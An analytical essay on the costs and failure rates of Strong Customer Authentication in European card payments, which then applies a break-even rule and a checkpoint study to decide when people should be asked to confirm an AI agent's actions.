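Soon after enforcement began in Britain, 79% of the payments that went through 3-D Secure succeeded, according to Forter data in an article by Ochiana (2023). Incorrect details were the most common cause of failure, stopping 11% of payments, though some of the people who entered them were presumably thieves. Customers abandoned another 8%, and technical problems stopped 2%.

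In Forter's more recent European data, issuers' refusals caused 15.6% of failures, abandonment 12.6% and technical problems 11.5%. Rejected exemptions were more common than any of these, but they don't necessarily end a sale, because the merchant can often resubmit the payment with a challenge. About a third of the failures have no stated cause, and mistyped codes may account for some of them.

Sometimes the authentication request reaches the wrong person. Forter mentions families who share a card, where the relative who gets the request isn't the one shopping. An AI agent would have the same problem if it sent a confirmation request to a finance manager who was on holiday.

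### Forecasts and what followed

The best-known forecast of SCA's cost came out about three months before the legal deadline. 451 Research predicted that Europe would lose €57 billion in economic activity in the first 12 months, according to Stripe's *SCA study forecasts €57 billion loss in economic activity in Europe*. That was nearly 10% of the €592 billion in online sales the firm expected in the EU in 2019, according to Rolfe's *The impact of SCA*.

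Stripe, a payment company that was building software to help merchants with SCA, commissioned the study. The researchers surveyed 500 payment professionals and 1,000 consumers in five countries. Such a survey can show whether businesses feel prepared, but it is weak evidence of how many shoppers will abandon a purchase at a step they haven't yet seen.

A later forecast by the payments consultancy CMSPI was almost twice as high. In tests, 35% of payments through the new version of 3-D Secure failed, and The Paypers reported that this would mean €108.1 billion in lost sales at 2019 volumes. A 35% failure rate would cause that loss only if about €309 billion of purchases went through the protocol and every failed payment was a lost sale. CMSPI works only for merchants, who wanted more time to prepare.

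Nobody could test either forecast properly, because supervisors delayed enforcement and the pandemic then pushed shoppers online. The value of online card payments in France grew by 13% in 2020, according to OSMP's *Rapport annuel 2020* (2021). It might have grown faster without SCA, but it did not collapse. French remote card payments were still growing in 2025, by about €22 billion that year, according to OSMP figures.

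Early failure rates were nonetheless high. In April 2021, two retail associations told the EBA in a letter that an estimated 31% of transactions were failing across Europe, compared with 2–5% before SCA. The letter, EuroCommerce's *Measuring the impact on Strong Customer Authentication in Europe* (2021), blamed poor customer enrolment, unresolved technical faults and issuers that insisted on SCA when an exemption applied. EMA (2022), a trade body for electronic money firms, cited Mastercard data showing that about 22% of card payments in browsers and up to 53% of those in apps failed at the issuer's challenge in the first half of 2021.

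The failure rate before SCA is disputed. In early 2019, the fraud-prevention company Ravelin found that 3-D Secure was already losing one payment in five and taking an average of 37 seconds (*One fifth of payments sent to 3D Secure are lost*, 2019). If Ravelin is right, SCA increased the number of challenges much more than the failure rate per challenge. The retailers complained that Europe had no common measure.

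CMSPI's estimate of the failure rate fell to 24% in July 2021, which it extrapolated to more than €75 billion of sales "at risk" in a year (The Paypers' *CMSPI releases SCA Economic Impact Assessment July 2021 analysis* (2021)). By September the estimate was back up to 29%, or €90 billion (The Paypers' *CMSPI releases its SCA Economic Impact Assessment for September 2021* (2021)). These sums are the total value of failed payments, which is much more than anyone lost. Banks were also turning away good customers before SCA, which CMSPI estimated cost retailers more than €20 billion a year (The Paypers' *CMSPI releases SCA Economic Impact Assessment August 2021 analysis* (2021)).

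The first page of Forter's 2026 report presents the oldest forecast as if it were an actual loss, listing €57 billion as "European checkout losses attributed to SCA friction". Later, the report correctly describes the figure as a projection from 2019.

### Genuine customers who still drop out

Forter's own measurements are more useful. In June 2026, it examined about 723,000 European payments that it had approved as genuine but that still went to a challenge. Counting only these payments removes most of the thieves. About one in six failed or was abandoned by the customer:

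| Country | Drop-off among approved customers |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 6.9% |
| France | 16.2% |
| Spain | 20.0% |
| Italy | 21.8% |
| Germany | 24.5% |
| Austria | 25.5% |

Forter sells software that helps merchants avoid challenges, so it benefits when these numbers look alarming. The sample comes from its own clients, excluding some marketplaces it considered unrepresentative, and Forter itself decided which customers were genuine.

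Some lost buyers also return. A shopper whose app crashes may try again an hour later or use another card. In the survey for Stripe, 52% of shoppers who abandoned a purchase bought from a competitor instead, which hurts the first shop but not the economy as a whole.

One of Forter's case studies suggests that fewer customers are lost for good than the drop-off rates imply. The travel company that cut its challenges from 100% of payments to 7% raised its completion rate by only 7%. If one in six challenged customers had been lost for good, completion should have risen by about twice as much. Many of those who failed probably tried again, though this company's customers may have been unusually persistent.

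The drop-off rates also apply only to challenged payments. After France finished introducing SCA, about a third of online card payments went through it, according to OSMP's *Annual Report of the Observatory for the Security of Payment Means 2021* (2023). If that share still holds, a drop-off of 16.2% affects about 5% of French online payments. In Britain, Ochiana reported that merchants used 3-D Secure for only 10% of transactions, so a drop-off of 6.9% would affect fewer than 1%. Merchants can reduce their losses both by using more exemptions and by improving the challenge.

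### What the national differences suggest about design

British and German shoppers face much the same legal requirement, yet the drop-off in Germany is more than three times as high. Forter attributes much of the difference to how banks built the authentication step. Many traditional German and Italian banks send the shopper from the shop's checkout to a page on the bank's website. These pages were designed for desktop computers and often break on a phone or a weak connection. British banks had a later deadline and mostly used the extra time to build challenges that open directly in the banking app.

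Differences between banks in the same country support this explanation. In Germany, the digital bank N26 has a drop-off of 21.5%, compared with 30.7% at the Sparkassen savings banks. But N26's drop-off is still three times the British average, so good software can't explain the whole difference. British merchants and banks may also choose different payments to challenge, and shoppers in some countries may be more used to authenticating.

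Genuine customers of the major banks drop out 7–12 percentage points more often on mobile devices than on the web. At the French bank Crédit Agricole, 29% drop out on mobile devices and 17% on the web.

French data from the first year of the new methods are better evidence that design and practice matter, because they follow one country over time. In September 2020, the failure rate for strong authentication was more than ten percentage points higher than for the old method, a single texted code. By mid-2021 the gap had shrunk to about three points. OSMP attributes the narrowing to customers' growing familiarity with the new methods, and the remaining gap to banking apps' need for a stable connection and up-to-date software.

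The *Rapport annuel 2014* of the OSCP, the OSMP's predecessor, reported that the failure rate for strongly authenticated payments in France was approaching that for unauthenticated ones. The banks then had to introduce new methods to comply with PSD2, and customers had to learn how to authenticate again. AI developers who redesign their approval screens every few months could cause the same trouble.

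France also phased in enforcement by amount. In October 2020, issuers began rejecting non-compliant payments above €2,000. They lowered the threshold in steps until May 2021, when enforcement began to cover every payment. This gave merchants time to repair faults while few purchases were affected. A confirmation law could likewise start with the most serious actions.

However, smartphone authentication has shut some older people, disabled people and people without digital devices out of online payments, according to the European Commission's evaluation of PSD2 in a Council of the EU document. French banks kept alternatives. In 2022, about two-thirds of their active online cardholders used an app, most of the others combined a texted or spoken code with a password, and 3% used a device such as a small code generator from the bank.

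The easiest way to confirm an AI agent's payment would be for the finance manager to tap a notification that opens the request, with the invoice attached, without having to find a website, log in and search for the right payment.

Lawmakers also need a plan for outages. OSMP recommended that if an issuer's authentication server stops responding, the card network should answer in its place and tell the issuer it has done so. The issuer can then assess the risk and accept the payment without SCA. Similarly, if the approval system for AI actions failed, a company could let its agent pay salaries up to last month's amounts while holding any transfer to a new account.

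### An estimate from Italian banks

A failure rate counts only customers who reach the challenge, so it would miss anyone who shops less online or uses a different card because they dislike the step. *Innovation in Customer Authentication Methods, Card-Based Internet Payments and User Experience* (Ardizzi, 2017) looked for this wider effect in half-yearly reports from 2012 to 2016 by about 50 Italian payment providers, which represent about 80% of the country's online credit card payments.

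The statistical model has roughly this form:

ln(online spending per card) = constant + *b* × share of payments authenticated with 3-D Secure + other factors

It compares each provider with itself over time and allows for changes that affected all of them. Ardizzi estimated *b* at about −0.35, so a provider whose share rose by one percentage point had about 0.3% less online spending per card. Taken literally, going from no authentication to full authentication would cut spending by about 30%, because *e*^−0.35 is about 0.70.

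That effect is large, but providers chose when to introduce 3-D Secure. If a bank introduced it while issuing cards to people who rarely shop online, its spending per card would fall for an unrelated reason. Ardizzi's result held in several versions of the model, including some designed to address this sort of problem, but none can rule it out completely. Total online card spending in Italy rose throughout the period.

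Some customers may have switched to another card instead of giving up. Where providers used more 3-D Secure on credit cards, people spent more online with prepaid cards, most of which did not yet have it. This result was statistically significant in only some of the models. The study also predates the widespread use of fingerprints in banking apps, and its data do not distinguish fixed passwords from one-time codes, so today's effect could well be smaller.

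### Costs and benefits across the EU

The European Commission took most of its cost figures from a study it had commissioned, *A study on the application and impact of Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (De Groen, Kiss-Gálfalvi and colleagues, 2023). The study estimated that introducing SCA cost about €5 billion, of which banks bore about €3.9 billion and merchants about €0.8 billion. It also put the value of failed transactions at up to €33.5 billion.

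The Commission rightly objected to calling that second sum a cost. If the shop doesn't sell the €180 coat, it keeps the coat and loses only its profit on the sale. The shopper may also buy the coat in person or pay in another way. In the Commission's view, only a small fraction of the €33.5 billion was a real loss.

The evaluation weighs these costs against a reduction in fraud worth about €0.9 billion a year. At that rate, the savings would take five to six years to cover the cost of introducing SCA, not counting any lost sales. The €0.9 billion estimate may be too high, since remote card fraud fell by only about €0.17 billion in 2021, although fraud might have risen without SCA.

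The evaluation lists the lost business as a one-off cost, yet Forter's data show that drop-off continues. If €33.5 billion in payments failed every year and just 3% of that were truly lost business, the loss would exceed the yearly saving from reduced fraud. Nobody has measured the actual percentage, so it is unclear whether SCA saves Europe more than it costs.

### A break-even rule

A simple rule can help to decide when asking is worthwhile. Ask if:

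*p* · *c* · *L* > *k* + (1 − *p*) · *a* · *V*

- *p* is the chance that the action is harmful.
- *c* is the chance that asking stops a harmful action.
- *L* is the loss if the harmful action goes ahead.
- *k* is the cost of asking, such as the approver's time.
- *a* is the chance that asking loses a good action.
- *V* is the value of that good action.

The left side is the harm that asking is expected to prevent, and the right side is the cost of the request plus the expected loss of good actions.

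Suppose a shopper makes a €100 purchase on which the merchant earns €20, and the chance of fraud is 0.00091, or about one in 1,100. Suppose also that SCA stops 75% of fraud, in line with the 70–80% gap in the EBA's data for 2020, that the drop-off is 6.9%, as in Britain, and that asking is free. These inputs are illustrative, and the 75% may be too high.

The expected benefit of asking is 0.00091 × 0.75 × €100, or about €0.07. The expected cost is 0.99909 × 0.069 × €20, or about €1.38, which is about 20 times the benefit. With Germany's drop-off of 24.5%, the cost would rise to €4.90. The calculation also assumes there is no fee for asking, which is optimistic. The retailers' letter lists a Mastercard fee of €0.04 for each use of the old version of 3-D Secure, more than half the expected benefit.

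Asking would be worthwhile only if the chance of fraud were above about 1.8%. This is a good reason to exempt ordinary purchases and challenge suspicious ones.

The rule is a poor argument for abolishing SCA because it leaves out deterrence. The chance of fraud is low partly because thieves know that an issuer may challenge them. If issuers stopped challenging payments, criminals would try far more stolen cards. The rule can help issuers decide whether to challenge one more payment when they already challenge many, but they can't use it to estimate how much fraud there would be without any challenges.

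The answer also depends on whose losses are counted. If half of the lost shoppers buy the same thing elsewhere, the economy loses about half as much as the merchant. Forter points out that once a payment passes 3-D Secure, the issuer usually bears any fraud loss instead of the merchant. If the shopper gives up, the issuer loses only its fee, so it has a reason to ask for authentication more often than the merchant would like.

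### The same rule for AI actions

The result can be very different for an AI agent whose mistakes are expensive. Suppose one action in 1,000 would cause a loss of €100,000, and a person asked to confirm it would stop it only 20% of the time. Suppose also that reading each request takes one minute of a manager's time, which costs €1 at €60 an hour, and that asking loses 6.9% of good actions, each worth €50.

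| | €100 purchase | AI action |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm (*p*) | 0.00091 | 0.001 |
| Chance that asking stops it (*c*) | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| Loss (*L*) | €100 | €100,000 |
| Cost of asking (*k*) | €0 | €1 |
| Chance of losing a good action (*a*) | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| Value of a good action (*V*) | €20 | €50 |
| **Expected benefit of asking** | **€0.07** | **€20** |
| **Expected cost of asking** | **€1.38** | **€4.45** |

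These inputs are also illustrative. Nobody has measured how many good AI actions are lost in practice, so the 6.9% comes from British shoppers. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers denied about 14% of legitimate requests on the most effective screen. With that figure, the cost would be about €8, still well below the benefit.

So asking can be worthwhile even if the approver misses four out of five harmful actions, as long as the loss is large enough. If the loss were only €100, the benefit would be €0.02, and the agent should go ahead without asking.

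The rule also lets a company estimate the effect of approval fatigue in euros. Anthropic measured a decline in refusals from about 17% to about 5%, which would cut the benefit of asking in the example above from €17 to €5. Each unnecessary request therefore takes a minute and also makes the next important request less likely to get proper attention. A company that judges each request separately will miss this second effect and ask too often.

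For the manufacturer's €18,400 invoice, whether asking is worth the cost depends on the information the agent already has. If the supplier and account number are familiar and the chance of harm is 0.1%, the benefit of asking is €3.68, slightly less than the cost. If the account number has just changed and the chance of harm is 5%, the benefit is €184. The amount is the same in both cases, so a law based only on payment size would treat them the same.

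The rule is much less help with rare disasters. Suppose a wrong chlorine dose could cause €1 billion of harm. Asking is worth €2 if the chance of that harm is one in 100 million, and €20 if it is one in 10 million. Since asking costs €4.45, it is worthwhile only at the higher chance, and nobody can tell which chance is right. This is another reason to rely on fixed limits for such actions.

Waiting for approval can itself cause harm. If the plant's sensors detect contamination and the agent proposes a higher chlorine dose, raising the dose promptly could be worth far more than €50. The health authority could let the agent raise the dose quickly within a safe range but require a person to approve any large reduction.

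### Asking partway through a task

Asking for confirmation can save time. In a task with many steps, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows, and a check at the right moment saves the agent from starting again. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people supervise existing agents. When the final result was wrong, they usually read the history from the beginning, found the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the later steps.

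The researchers then built a model for choosing when to ask for confirmation. For each possible checkpoint, it adds the time to check the work to the expected time to find and correct any mistakes and redo the affected work. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the set of checkpoints with the lowest expected total time.

For example, the simulated shopping agent in their experiment took eight steps and had an 87.5% chance of getting each one right, so its chance of getting all eight right was 0.875⁸, or about 34%. Redoing a step took 20 seconds. If the agent made a mistake in the first step and the user checked only at the end, redoing the work would take 160 seconds. A check after four steps would reduce that to 80 seconds.

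In the main experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every type of task twice, once with checkpoints chosen by the model and once with a single check at the end. The checkpoints reduced the average completion time by 13.54%, from about 265 to 229 seconds. The reduction was 17% for shopping, 16% for the game and 7% for image editing. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the checkpoints.

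The benefit depended on when the mistake happened. Checkpoints cut task time by about 29% when the mistake came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when it came late. Participants had more checks to do, but each took 38% less time because it covered only the most recent steps.

These results probably overstate the benefit for a reliable agent. Six of each participant's seven trials contained a mistake. An agent that got 99% of its steps right would complete a 12-step task without a mistake about 89% of the time, so the model would trigger confirmation requests much less often. The experiment also had no comparison with approval of every step, which is closer to what California's SB 833 would have required.

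Even so, the experiment suggests that *k* in the break-even rule can be negative. The manufacturer's agent might do well to ask after matching 40 invoices to their orders but before preparing any payments. The manager could then correct a misunderstanding once instead of rejecting 40 transfers. The manager would still need to approve a changed account number, because the agent might encounter one after that check.

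The model measures only time, so a deleted file or a leaked document counts as no worse than a delay. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include other kinds of harm, and that agents always stop before high-stakes actions, however accurate they are. Companies don't need a law to make them adopt checkpoints that save their own employees' time, but they may need one when someone else would suffer the loss. A water utility that considered only its staff's time and its own repair bills would ask for confirmation too rarely, because a wrong dose would mostly harm the people who drink the water.
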